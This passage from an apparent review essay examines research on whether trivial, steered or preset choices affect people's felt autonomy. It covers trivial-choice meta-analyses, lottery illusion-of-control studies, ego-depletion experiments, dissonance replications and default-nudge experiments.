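| A reward | Which book to receive as a prize | 3 | 0.34 (−0.03 to 0.71) |

The largest effect came from choices that left the substance of the task entirely to someone else, so people evidently did not need control over that substance to become more motivated. SDT would suggest the opposite order. Its researchers have generally held that choices motivate people when they are meaningful, because such choices let people act on their own values and interests.

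It is doubtful that irrelevant choices work better than weightier ones. The difference between the five types of choice is highly significant if all the experiments were estimating the same effect, but not if the true effect differed between experiments (*p* = .23), and the results varied far too much for the first assumption to be plausible. The interval for irrelevant choices is well above zero under either assumption, though, and that matters more than the comparison between types for the question of whether people can feel motivated without controlling anything important.

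The two sets of samples also differed in more than the type of choice. In every sample with irrelevant choices, people made at least four of them, or rated a dozen or more pieces of music. In all 11 samples where people chose an activity, they chose only once. In seven of those 11, the experimenters had also made one activity more attractive than the others or gently pressed people to pick it, so that everyone would do the same thing. The number of choices seems to matter a good deal by itself, since the effect was 0.63 when people made two to four choices and 0.23 when they made one.

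A direct comparison within one experiment (Reeve, Nix and Hamm, 2003) gives a different impression. Some participants chose only which versions of a task to do, while others also made choices about their pace. Compared with having no choice, the effect was 0.19 for the first group and 1.04 for the second. The second group made more choices in total, so this isn't a clean test either, but it is a reason not to conclude that people don't care about controlling how they work.

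### The eight samples

The result for irrelevant choices comes from eight samples, totaling 388 people, in only six research reports. Lepper was an author on the reports for three of the samples, and one of those three had by far the largest effect. Without that sample, the average effect falls to a little under 0.5, on a rough calculation from the individual results. This is still a respectable effect, but a few research groups produced most of the evidence for it.

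Two of the samples came from aerobics classes. Participants rated about a dozen pieces of music, and the experimenters told them that the class music would reflect their preferences and those of other participants. A comparison group heard the same music without this assurance. As in Thompson and Wankel's health club, the groups differed only in what they believed. But here even people who received the assurance had only a small influence on the music, because they shared the playlist with everyone else. In the smaller experiment, which had 34 people, interest and enjoyment were still 0.98 higher in the group that received the assurance.

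Another pair of samples came from *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999), which compared Anglo American and Asian American children. The Anglo American children were less motivated whenever someone else chose for them. The Asian American children were most motivated when people they trusted chose for them. In the experiment with irrelevant details, the Asian American children enjoyed the task far more when they chose for themselves than when someone with no tie to them chose (*d* = 1.42), but far less than when somebody close to them chose (*d* = −1.07). The average of these effects (0.19) misleadingly suggests that choice has a weak effect. SDT's definition of autonomy allows for these results, and they mean that trust can produce some of the benefits that people usually credit to choice.

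### Why would a trivial choice help?

Patall and colleagues discuss three explanations. The first is that trivial choices are easy. Some psychologists think that deciding uses up a limited supply of self-control, and that picking a name uses less of it than picking a topic. The second is that the choices aren't trivial to the people who make them, because a name or a piece of music lets them express who they are. The third is that the difference comes from the people who aren't given a choice. A pupil can see why a teacher would assign a topic, but might be annoyed at being assigned a nickname for no reason.

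If annoyance were the main cause, the benefit of choosing should be largest in comparison with people who knew they had been denied a choice. In experiments by Romin Tafarodi and colleagues, some participants chose the names in a text before reading it. One comparison group stated its preferences but received random names, and another never learned that a choice existed. In all three samples that Patall and colleagues list, the choosers' advantage in enjoyment was larger over the group that didn't know about the choice (1.16, 0.64 and 0.43) than over the group whose preferences were ignored (0.51, −0.31 and −0.21). The samples are small, but they don't support the idea that annoyance explains the effect.

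Self-expression is therefore the more promising explanation, and it also fits Cordova and Lepper's finding about personalised stories. The idea that easy choices preserve self-control may explain why the benefit levelled off once people had made five or more choices, but not why a trivial choice helps at all.

### Lottery numbers and chocolates

Other researchers have studied whether a meaningless choice makes people think they can influence the result. A year before the nursing-home study, Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had not. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing creates an illusion of control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that Langer's tickets carried things like pictures of football players. People who chose may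 have kept their ticket because they liked the player on it, or because they expected to regret giving up a ticket they had picked if it won.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons found little evidence of the illusion of control in 17 experiments, mostly online, with 10,825 participants, though they had expected it to be robust. In the first experiment, some people chose three numbers from one to six and others received three at random. They won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. The choosers rated how likely they felt they were to win at 5.49 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the others at 5.45. In a later experiment, people could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

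To check whether bets of a few cents were too crude a measure to detect a feeling, the experimenters ran a lottery in two forms. When each of the six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% for the lowest number to 60% for the highest, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20. The bets did therefore reflect real control, though people responded to it rather weakly, given that choosing the best number raised the chance of winning from an average of 35% to 60%.

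The illusion seemed to appear when Klusowski and colleagues asked for numerical probabilities. With three identical boxes, one of which contained a dollar, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 32.1% for non-choosers. But about three quarters of participants said their box was no more likely to win than chance would imply, so a minority produced the whole difference. A few people might believe from the start that the middle box is luckier. If they can choose, they take it and report a good chance. If the computer assigns the boxes, most of them get a different one and report a poor chance. The two groups would then differ even though choosing had not changed anyone's beliefs. Consistent with this, choosers gave the box they thought most likely to win no higher a probability than non-choosers did.

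In one of the experiments, conducted in a laboratory, people either picked one of four identical-looking chocolates or received one at random. The experimenters said that the flavours might differ, though all the chocolates were the same. Afterwards the choosers rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9 and the others at 7.00, a difference easily explained by chance. In a related experiment with pictures, choosing greatly increased expected satisfaction (7.84 against 6.04), but only when labels identified the flavours.

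Klusowski and colleagues conclude that choice simply allows people to get what they want. This is a convincing account of lotteries, but it goes further than their evidence as a general claim, because nobody in these experiments had to keep at a task and, apart from the chocolates, the questions were about the chance of a good result.

### When the task takes effort

Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, did study a task that takes effort. Undergraduates at Rutgers University-Newark played a game in which they shot aliens with "blasters" that they charged by tapping a key very fast. Some blasters needed 11 to 20 taps and others 21 to 30. The blasters' colours showed which were which, but players had to work this out for themselves. Players did notice the difference. In an experiment without choices, their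 average rating of the easy blasters rose from 4.08 to 5.32 out of 7 over the game, while their rating of the hard ones fell from 4.67 to 2.82.

In other versions of the game, players sometimes chose between two blasters that needed the same amount of effort, so their choice couldn't reduce their work. Only in the last experiment did they sometimes get a free choice that gave them real control over the effort. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues conclude that illusory choice may not be enough to raise motivation when a task is effortful, and that people may need actual control to perform better. Performance is a slightly awkward measure here, since players in the experiment without choices already succeeded on more than 95% of trials and had little room to improve.

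Illusory choices did have a positive effect when the same game also contained free ones. The experimenters attribute this to association. A player who has learned that choosing can save effort may respond well to a choice that saves none. Someone who wanted to motivate people while giving them little control could therefore mix a few real choices with many empty ones, though it is unclear how long the players would keep responding.

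### Ownership and influence

These results fit together reasonably well if we separate ownership, the feeling that an action is mine, from influence, the feeling that what I do affects the result, much as Deci and Ryan separated autonomy from perceived control. Ordinary language often doesn't distinguish the two feelings, and neither do some psychologists. In *Turning "Play" into "Work" and "Work" into "Play"*, a survey of research on motivation, Lepper and Henderlong (2000) use "control" both for the pleasure that even infants take in acting on their surroundings, which is about influence, and for de Charms's contrast between origins and pawns, which is about ownership.

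Naming a player in a maths game can make the game feel like the child's own without giving her any reason to think the name will help with the sums. Klusowski and colleagues mostly asked about influence, and people who had none mostly didn't report any. Players of the blaster game wanted to tap less, and choosing between two equally tiring blasters didn't reduce the tapping. A person can feel ownership because of a small choice and still judge her influence quite accurately, so the designer doesn't need to mislead her.

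People were no happier with a chocolate they had picked themselves, which suggests that picking alone doesn't create a sense of ownership that increases enjoyment. Perhaps this is because a blind choice between identical cups expresses nothing about the chooser. The same goes for a choice between two blasters in nearly the same shade of green, whereas a name that someone has made up does express something about them. On this account, a choice can create ownership even if it is irrelevant to the outcome, but the options have to differ in some way that the person cares about.

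This is an interpretation of experiments designed for other purposes, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it neatly. Klusowski and colleagues did not ask whether a lottery number felt like the participant's own, and Sullivan-Toole and colleagues measured liking and success rather than either feeling. A bigger problem is that choice also makes people feel more capable. Across eight samples in the meta-analysis, it raised perceived competence by 0.59, though its effect on later learning was only 0.10 and not reliably different from zero. In one of Tafarodi's experiments, men who had picked the names in a text felt considerably more competent at the task (about 0.8) but did worse on the later test of learning (−0.51). Feeling competent differs from believing that one's choice of names improved the result, but the two are close enough to suggest that ownership can inflate people's view of their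 own performance. Lottery experiments would not reveal this, because lotteries involve no skill.

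## Steered choices and empty consultation: what happens when people notice

In the lottery, chocolate and blaster experiments, the experimenters did not care which option people picked. Outside the laboratory, people who offer a choice often want a particular answer. A manager may ask for volunteers while looking at one employee, or invite comments on a plan that the board has already approved. The staff then appear to have a say, but somebody else has largely settled the result.

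### A choice with a push

Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998), in *Ego Depletion*, tested the idea that all acts of will draw on one limited supply of energy. On this theory, someone who has just resisted a plate of cookies will give up sooner on a hard puzzle, because the effort has caused "ego depletion". The researchers suspected that choosing uses up the same supply. They asked students to make a speech about a rise in tuition fees, and varied how each student came to argue for one side.

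The experimenters assigned some students a side. They told others, in what they labelled the "high choice" condition, that the decision was entirely up to them, but added that one side already had enough speakers and that taking the other would help the study a great deal. Half of these students heard that the study needed speeches for the increase, and half heard that it needed speeches against it. All of these students agreed to the request.

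Reversing the request reversed every speech, a difference of 100 percentage points, so the steering was as strong as it could be. Yet the students presumably had considerable actual control, since anyone who had insisted on the other side would probably have been given it.

The high-choice students then gave up sooner on an unsolvable tracing puzzle than the students who were assigned a side. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that making a meaningful personal choice is depleting. This was hard to reconcile with SDT, which predicts that choosing freely gives people energy.

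Moller, Deci and Ryan (2006), in *Choice and Ego-Depletion*, replied that the students had options but not choice in SDT's sense, because refusing would have let the experimenter down. A person who complies to avoid seeming unhelpful is acting under pressure, even if nobody threatens her. They call this a controlled choice. In an autonomous choice, such as the choice of puzzles in Zuckerman and colleagues' yoked experiment, nobody hints at which option to pick. They also cite a 1980 experiment by Pittman and colleagues, in which a very similar request led people to see their action as caused by something outside themselves.

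Their argument is weaker where they treat unanimous compliance as a sign that the students felt compelled. Unanimity is good evidence of steering, but people can all do the same thing without feeling compelled, as museum visitors do when they follow arrows on the floor. Someone has to ask the students to find out whether they feel compelled.

### Three experiments on pressure

In the first of Moller and colleagues' three experiments, 37 undergraduates prepared to record a speech on whether high schools should teach psychology. One group chose a side without any hint. The experimenters matched the sides taken by the other two groups to these choices. One of these groups heard Baumeister's script, and again everyone complied. The experimenter told the other group which side to take and said they had no choice.

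All three groups then worked on the unsolvable puzzle for up to 30 minutes. Free choosers kept going for 24 minutes on average, students without a choice for 21, and pushed students for 15. Only the difference between free choosers and pushed students was statistically significant. Still, the averages suggest that being pushed toward an option may reduce persistence more than plainly having no choice.

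In the second experiment, 25 students picked activities for later in the session, such as watching a film or listening to music. They then searched two dense pages of symbols for differences while holding one hand in the air. Students who had chosen freely kept going for about nine minutes, compared with about five for those who had been steered toward a choice.

The third experiment repeated these choices with 33 students, who then crossed out letters in a statistics textbook according to complicated rules. This time three of the pushed students refused the suggestion. The experimenters replaced them with three who complied, leaving 15 in each group, and report that including the refusers didn't change the main results. Students who chose freely worked for almost 15 minutes, compared with a little over 11 for those who were pushed.

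Only this third experiment measured felt autonomy. After the letter task, students rated their earlier choice of activities on nine statements about locus of causality, volition and perceived choice, which Moller and colleagues had adapted from Reeve, Nix and Hamm. Students who were pushed noticed it and felt less autonomous because of it, scoring 41.53 out of 63, compared with 50.20 for those who chose freely.

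The pushed students did not feel very unfree, however. On the original scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 4.6, above the midpoint, and the free choosers averaged 5.6. A request that 15 of 18 students obeyed lowered felt autonomy by about one point. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few students, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

Moller and colleagues argue that the loss of felt autonomy explains why pushed students did worse on the letter task. The evidence is thin. Felt autonomy predicted how well students did but not how long they kept going, and students rated their autonomy after the task, so doing poorly could have affected their ratings. The Sobel test, which checks whether an effect runs through an intermediate variable, also seems to contain an error. The published value is 2.27, but applying the usual formula to the article's other figures gives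 about 1.8, which is not statistically significant.

### What persistence measures

A bigger problem is that later research has undermined ego depletion itself. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Vohs and colleagues (2021) used 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants and found 0.06. Neither estimate differs reliably from zero. In Moller and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the gap in persistence between free and pushed students was about one standard deviation each time, calculated from the published test statistics. A polite request seems unlikely to drain so much energy when laborious self-control exercises drain almost none.

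These large trials did not use a choice as the tiring task, so they don't directly refute the three experiments. But they remove the main reason for treating short persistence as a sign of lost energy. Persisting at a dull task is also a favour to the experimenter, and a student who has just done one favour may be less inclined to do another. In that case, the push would still have shortened persistence, but by reducing goodwill rather than willpower. The autonomy ratings are the most useful part of this work because they don't depend on ego depletion, though they come from only 30 people.

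### A reminder that refusing is possible

Baumeister's script grew out of research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions are inconsistent. In an "induced compliance" experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion. Dissonance researchers have generally expected students to shift their opinion toward the essay if they feel free to refuse, because the shift helps them make sense of having written it. Students who are ordered to write the essay can explain it by the order instead. So for decades, experimenters needed people who felt free to refuse but still did as they were asked.

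Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the prediction on 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. At most laboratories, the essay had to support higher tuition fees at the student's own university. Before the experiment, average support for this was about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. The experimenter told one group to begin writing. The experimenter told a second group that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you", and these students agreed aloud to write and signed a form stating that they would get their credit or payment either way. A third group was also told that the choice was theirs but wrote about other policies the university might look into.

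Students who had received the reminder rated how free they had felt to decline the essay at 6.50 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.44 for those who had not received it. Yet students in every group could refuse, and those who did skipped the essay and carried on. The reminder therefore changed students' beliefs about their freedom much more than it changed their actual freedom. It also made those beliefs more accurate, because nobody had told the students under orders that they could refuse.

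Few students used their freedom to refuse. About 11% of those reminded that they had a choice refused the unwelcome essay or strayed from the instructions, compared with 6% of those ordered to write it. Vaidis and colleagues had designed the procedure to encourage compliance. About a quarter of the participants in an earlier, fully computerized experiment had refused to write, so the researchers added a conversation with an experimenter. The experimenter told students they could refuse in the same conversation that made refusing harder. At a university in Oman, 40 students, roughly half of those taking part, still refused, and the researchers excluded that laboratory under a rule they had set in advance.

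Feeling free made no difference to students' opinions. Support for the essay's position, which the experimenters had chosen, rose by 1.00 point among students given the reminder and by 0.97 among those ordered to write it. The replication's estimate of the effect was 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 2.40 in the experiment it was modeled on, which Croyle and Cooper published in 1983 with ten students per group. Students who wrote about other policies shifted by only 0.47 points, so writing the unwelcome essay did change opinions a little. The inconsistency may have bothered the students, or they may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

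Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, grouping students by how free they said they had felt instead of by what the experimenter had told them. Among students who wrote against their own opinion, only those who reported a lot of freedom brought their opinion into line with the essay. Pauer, Linne and Erb think this supports the original theory, and that the experimenter's reminder may be a poor way to create a sense of choice in modern laboratories, where consent forms already stress that taking part is voluntary.

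The replicators sympathise with the point about consent forms but are not convinced by the rest. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that the new pattern is a correlation nobody predicted. A student with strong views about tuition fees is hard to persuade and may also feel less free while writing in favour of the fees. Among students who wrote about other policies, the relationship ran the other way, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

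If the example of the student with strong views is right, two students with the same opportunity to refuse will rate their freedom differently because one minds the essay more. The question about declining also measures only perceived choice, which Reeve, Nix and Hamm found to be an inadequate indicator. Vaidis and colleagues therefore have excellent evidence that a few sentences can raise perceived choice, but none about whether students wrote more willingly.

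### Speaking after the decision

Consultation lets people speak but doesn't always give them influence. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) separated the two by giving students a task with a performance goal. One group could give their views before the experimenter set the goal. A second group could speak only after the experimenter had announced it, too late to affect it. A third group had no chance to speak.

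Students rated the procedure fairest when they spoke before the goal was set, less fair when they spoke afterwards, and least fair when they never spoke. Speaking afterwards made the procedure seem fairer than silence did, even though it could not affect the goal. The chance of influence also mattered, since speaking beforehand raised the ratings further.

Perhaps the students who spoke after the decision imagined that they had some influence. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students' ratings of their own control accounted for only part of the benefit of speaking. Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing rarely makes people overrate their chances, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on an illusion of control as the explanation, although talking to a person who might relent is different from picking a lottery number. A better explanation for the rest of the benefit is that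 listening to people treats them as group members whose opinions are worth having.

None of this shows that empty consultation makes people feel autonomous. A student can feel pressured to pursue a goal, or pursue it gladly, whether or not they consider the procedure fair. If the benefit comes from being treated as a valued member of the group, much of it would count as relatedness in SDT. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because being listened to raises scores on autonomy-support questionnaires.

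Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) studied what they call "pseudo voice" in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*. Pseudo voice occurs when a manager invites opinions without intending to consider them. In their survey, employees who believed their manager disregarded their views spoke up less, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict among colleagues.

This looks like the opposite of the 1990 result, but the situations differed. Lind's experimenter announced the goal first, so students who spoke afterwards had little reason to feel tricked, whereas the employees thought their manager was only pretending to consult them. People seem to tolerate having no influence better than being falsely offered it. This conclusion is tentative because it compares a short laboratory task with people's jobs, and neither research team randomly assigned people to honest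 or dishonest consultation. The direction of cause in the survey is also uncertain, because conflict within a team may make employees cynical about their manager.

Moreover, the survey measured what respondents believed. A manager who ignores every suggestion but takes careful notes and thanks people by name might score better than one who considers each suggestion seriously but has to turn most of them down.

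### Visible pressure and hidden steering

These studies are easy to cite as if they all concerned autonomy, but they mostly measured other things.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Felt autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Baumeister and colleagues | Persistence at a puzzle | No |
| Moller and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | Persistence, mood, interest in the task | No |
| Moller and colleagues, experiment 3 | The same, plus nine statements about the choice | Yes |
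| Vaidis and colleagues | Opinions, discomfort, freedom to decline | Perceived choice only |
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley | Fairness and perceived control | No |
| De Vries, Jehn and Terwel | Perceived disregard, speaking up, conflict | No |

In the two studies with relevant ratings, felt autonomy fell when an experimenter said aloud which answer would help, and perceived choice rose when an experimenter said aloud that students could decline. People apparently use visible signs of pressure, such as a request or an order, to judge how free they are. They can't perceive how much the outcome would have changed if the arranger had wanted something else, because they never see what they would have chosen under a different arrangement.

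SDT's own wording supports the same conclusion. Moller and colleagues write that controlled regulation involves "feeling pressured, coerced, or seduced into action". But people who are skillfully seduced don't feel seduced, though a clumsy attempt may well produce that feeling.

In an old magician's trick, an extreme case of a steered choice, the magician lays two cards on the table and asks a spectator to touch one. If she touches the card he wants her to have, he gives it to her. If she touches the other, he discards it and leaves her with the first. She has no control, since she gets the same card either way. But she has made a choice, and nobody told her which card to touch. Unless she suspects the trick, she would probably rate her autonomy higher than Moller's pushed students rated theirs, even though they, unlike her, could have refused.

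If steering lowers felt autonomy only when people notice it, autonomy ratings will favour skilful steering over clumsy steering. Suppose two managers get their staff to agree to the same plan. One pressures people in the corridor. The other schedules the rival plan for the end of a long meeting, when everyone wants to go home. Both managers controlled the decision equally, but the second manager's staff will probably report more autonomy.

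The experiments above show that ratings respond to pressure people can see, which supports only half of this account. To show that ratings don't respond to pressure people can't see, researchers need a way to change outcomes without anybody feeling pushed. Default options are the obvious candidate. The cleanest test would keep the amount of steering the same and vary only its visibility. For instance, researchers could get equal numbers of students in two groups to take one side of a debate, using an open request in one group and the order of the folders on the table in the other.

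People may eventually notice hidden steering. An employee who attends ten consultations can compare what she and her colleagues said with what the manager decided each time, and she will eventually draw conclusions about whether their input affects the decisions. A person who makes one choice and sees only her own result has no other results to compare it with.

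## Default options that change decisions but not the sense of autonomy

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In an "opt-out" format, the designer presets the option they want to promote. In an "opt-in" format, people get that option only if they choose it. An "active choice" has no default, so the person has to pick something. Defaults are one part of choice architecture, the way a designer selects, orders, words and presets options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for a change in choice architecture meant to steer people without removing options or making them much costlier.

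Defaults are a good test of autonomy ratings because they can strongly influence people's choices without taking away their control. An experimenter can change the default by preselecting a different option, and anyone who wants another option can easily switch to it. If autonomy ratings respond to influence itself, and not only to visible pressure, they should fall when a default changes many decisions.

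### A tick beside an insurance plan

Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2019), in *Are defaults supportive of autonomy?*, tested defaults with questions drawn from SDT. They told 139 psychology students at the University of Crete that the European Union was piloting subsidised health insurance for postgraduates. Each student received a table of three or nine plans that differed in price and coverage. Half also read that the EU had preselected one plan, which was marked with a tick. They could leave the tick in place or write an X next to another plan.

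The plan was chosen by 58% of students when it was already ticked and 39% when it was not, so the default raised its share by about 19 percentage points. The students then rated twelve statements covering the three experiences that Reeve, Nix and Hamm had compared. When there were three plans, the default lowered internal locus of causality from 6.16 to 5.06 on a 7-point scale. When there were nine, it had no effect on this rating. Arvanitis and colleagues had expected this difference, because a preselected plan may relieve someone facing a long and technical list. Perceived choice and volition did not change reliably with either number of plans.

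A drop of 1.1 points is large, slightly more than the drop Moller and colleagues produced by pushing students toward an activity. But each group had only about 35 students, and the researchers tested six outcomes. The difference between the three-plan and nine-plan results has a p-value of .009, which rises to about .05 after a standard correction for six tests. The figures for students' choices also combine the three-plan and nine-plan lists. The default may have changed many choices among three plans and few among nine, in which case the ratings would have reflected its actual influence after all.

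This default was also fairly conspicuous, since the students knew the EU had preselected the plan. One of the statements they rated was "I feel the selection I made is a product of my own thoughts", and a student who simply went along with the EU's choice had good reason to give it less than the top rating. Students who kept the default did report a less internal locus of causality (4.83) than those who rejected it (5.88), though students chose whether to keep it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

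### Green appliances and a 20-cent bonus

The largest set of experiments is part of the psychologist Patrik Michaelsen's doctoral thesis, *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges* (2021). Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström ran three online experiments with 2,083 participants in total. In the first, people imagined moving into an apartment and decided, for each of ten appliances, whether to pay an extra $1 to $7 in monthly rent for an environmentally friendly version. The form preset the green versions for one group and the standard versions for another. A third group had to answer yes or no for every appliance. Afterwards, everyone rated six statements about how much control they had over the decision and how deliberately they made it.

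The second experiment used the same appliances, but half of the people in each group first read a notice that the format of a choice can influence what people choose, and that this format would probably lead to a high, average or low number of green appliances. The third experiment used real money. Participants could keep a 20-cent bonus or donate it to hurricane relief. The default was donating for one group and keeping the money for another, and half of the participants again read a notice.

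| | Opt-out | Active choice | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** green appliances, out of 10 | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| Felt autonomy, from 1 to 9 | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| **Experiment 2:** green appliances, out of 10 | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| Felt autonomy, from 1 to 9 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| **Experiment 3:** share who donated | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Felt autonomy, from 1 to 9 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

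The choice format changed decisions in every experiment, and the opt-out group never felt less autonomous than the others. In the second experiment it felt slightly more autonomous than the opt-in group, a statistically significant difference. When Michaelsen and colleagues pooled the three experiments, felt autonomy was 0.035 standard deviations higher under opt-out than under active choice (95% confidence interval −0.072 to 0.143). The lower end of that interval would mean a loss of about a tenth of a point on the 9-point scale.

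The researchers also asked whether the format seemed to be trying to influence the choice, which they called perceived threat to freedom. With money at stake, the opt-out group rated this at 2.95 out of 9, compared with about 2.55 in the other two groups. The pooled difference from active choice was small but statistically significant, at 0.128 standard deviations. Asked whether they objected to the format, the opt-out group scored 2.64 and the opt-in group 2.59. People therefore seem to have noticed a slight push without minding it or feeling less in charge.

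### How much did the form decide?

In the first experiment, switching the form from opt-in to opt-out raised the average number of green appliances from 3.38 to 6.75 out of ten, a shift of about a third of the choices. Felt autonomy rose by only 0.33 points, or 4% of its scale's range, which could easily be due to chance, so the form's effect on choices could not be seen from the ratings alone.

The figure of 3.37 is an average difference between the groups and doesn't show how much the default changed any particular participant's choices. Each person saw only one version of the form, so nobody knows what a woman who chose seven green appliances would have chosen on the other version. The average would be about the same if everyone had shifted by three or four appliances, or if a third of the people had switched all ten and the rest had ignored the default. A few people may even have disliked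 the preset ticks and chosen fewer green appliances because of them.

With a yes-or-no decision, we can at least put limits on the number of people affected. In the third experiment, 44.4% donated under opt-out and 25.9% under opt-in, a difference of 18.5 percentage points. If the default put nobody off donating, 18.5% of the opt-out group donated because of it, or about four in ten of that group's donors. If it did put some people off, the share who donated because of it must be higher. But neither researchers nor the donors themselves can tell which people those were.

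Because the default changed the decisions of only 18.5% of people, the average ratings could hide a small loss of felt autonomy among them. Suppose that only these people felt less autonomous. A one-point drop for each of them would lower the group's average by less than 0.2 points. The published averages and standard deviations from the third experiment rule out an average drop of more than about 0.16 points relative to opt-in. This rules out a drop of more than about 0.85 points among the people who were steered, but not a smaller one. The loss that Moller and colleagues found would be about 1.3 points if their 7-point scale were stretched to nine points. On these assumptions, the default either did not lower the felt autonomy of the people it steered or lowered it less than an experimenter's spoken request did.

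### Can we trust the lack of an effect?

The experiments may have measured different things. The statements about control and deliberateness did not come from SDT, and none of them closely matches the locus-of-causality statements whose ratings changed with the default in Crete. A person can feel that they controlled a decision and thought about it, yet be less sure that the idea started with them. Still, Arvanitis and colleagues also measured volition and perceived choice, and found no reliable effect on either.

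Ceiling effects are only a partial concern, because the average ratings were close to 8 out of 9, which left little room for a default to increase felt autonomy but plenty of room to lower it. The scale could also detect small differences. In the third experiment, people who donated felt more autonomous than people who kept the money (*d* = 0.32), whichever format they had seen.

The stakes were low. Nobody in the first two experiments got an appliance or paid any rent, and people may not care much about influence over hypothetical choices. The bonus in the third experiment was only 20 cents, although that was 40% of what participants earned for taking part, and people in a pilot study were willing to do several minutes of dull work to keep it. The results are reasonable evidence about everyday defaults on websites and forms, but weak evidence about a default for a pension or a medical treatment.

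The exclusions in the first experiment are more troubling. The researchers removed anyone who could not correctly report how the form had worked, and most of those people were in the opt-out group. That group was left with 60 members, while the other two had 115 each. If the groups started out roughly equal, the opt-out group lost about half of its members and the others each lost about one in twenty. With such different exclusion rates, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

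The missing people also matter because their absence left a final sample of mostly people who understood what they were doing, and for them a high autonomy rating was accurate. On the opt-out form, ticking a box meant *rejecting* the green version, so someone who ticked every box believing that a tick meant yes would have ended up with no green appliances. That person had little actual control, since the outcome was the opposite of what they wanted, but they might have felt perfectly autonomous because they didn't know.

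The second experiment had clearer instructions and lost a smaller share of participants (16%, compared with 20% in the first), though the losses were still uneven. The third and largest experiment dropped only participants who misreported or didn't report their choice. Its groups were almost equal in size, and its autonomy ratings were nearly identical across formats. The exclusions are therefore a good reason to discount the first experiment, but they don't explain the overall result.

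### People expect to mind more than they do

People who only read about a default often expect that it would make them feel less autonomous. In the first of three online studies in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020) showed 455 participants a list of 14 green amenities for a new apartment. Participants read an explanation of how the list was meant to influence them and, without choosing any amenities, rated how autonomous they would have felt. Expected autonomy averaged 3.36 out of 5 when all the amenities were preselected. It averaged 3.89 both when none were preselected and when the list came with an open appeal to think of the environment and select as many as possible.

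Surprisingly, people did not expect an open appeal to matter, although this sort of visible pressure lowered felt autonomy in Moller and colleagues' experiment. They said the appeal would put them under more pressure than a neutral list, but less than the default. Perhaps they thought they could easily refuse a written appeal, while a default might affect them without their knowing. The explanation of the default had told them that people are usually unaware of nudges.

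In the last of the three studies, some participants read an explanation without that remark. Their expected autonomy was 3.48, compared with 3.22 for those who read the full explanation and 3.65 for those who saw no nudge. Wachner and colleagues conclude that people mainly worry about being influenced without noticing. This is plausible, but the difference between the two explanations was not statistically significant.

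The same team (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021) then compared expectations with experience in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*. They asked people to take a longer version of a survey, which would take an extra five minutes without pay. When the longer version was preselected, 61% of participants agreed to it, compared with 45% when it was not, but felt autonomy did not differ.

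These participants had no actual control over the length of the survey, but the researchers told them this only after they had rated their autonomy. Across the groups, they rated it at 3.83 out of 5, about as high as when people only imagined the choice. For a few minutes, many of them were in the same position as the man in Locke's locked room.

In a further experiment with 1,322 people, some imagined the choice and others made it. Among those who imagined it, expected autonomy was 3.90 without a default and 3.69 with an explained default. With an unexplained default it was 3.78, which did not differ reliably from either. Among those who made the choice, neither the default nor the explanation affected felt autonomy. But the default didn't reliably change their choices, so there was little reason to expect it to affect their sense of autonomy. The unexplained default did change choices among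 participants who remembered the preselected answer (62% against 45%), and Wachner and colleagues again found no difference in felt autonomy. However, this is a selected group, because it leaves out everyone who didn't remember the answer.

The researchers describe their findings as good news for the use of nudges, since people's fears did not come true. That is fair if people feared that being nudged would feel unpleasant. But people who read a description of a default know how it works and can consider how it would affect their decision, whereas people who have just made a choice know only how choosing felt. Those who expect to lose some autonomy may be making a judgment about influence, which pleasant feelings afterwards wouldn't refute.

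### Telling people about the default

Disclosing a default mostly doesn't lower people's ratings of their autonomy, which suggests they don't feel autonomous only because they are unaware of it. In the second appliance experiment, the notice changed neither felt autonomy nor the number of green appliances participants chose. Those who had read the notice and could say what it meant still chose an average of 7.31 green appliances under opt-out and 4.09 under opt-in. In *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder also found no effect of disclosure on felt autonomy, with 905 participants.

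The donation experiment is the exception, because people who read a notice reported slightly lower felt autonomy (7.84) than those who did not (7.99), a statistically significant difference. The difference came mainly from the active-choice group, whose form had nothing preselected. A warning about influence may make people slightly wary whether or not anyone is steering them.

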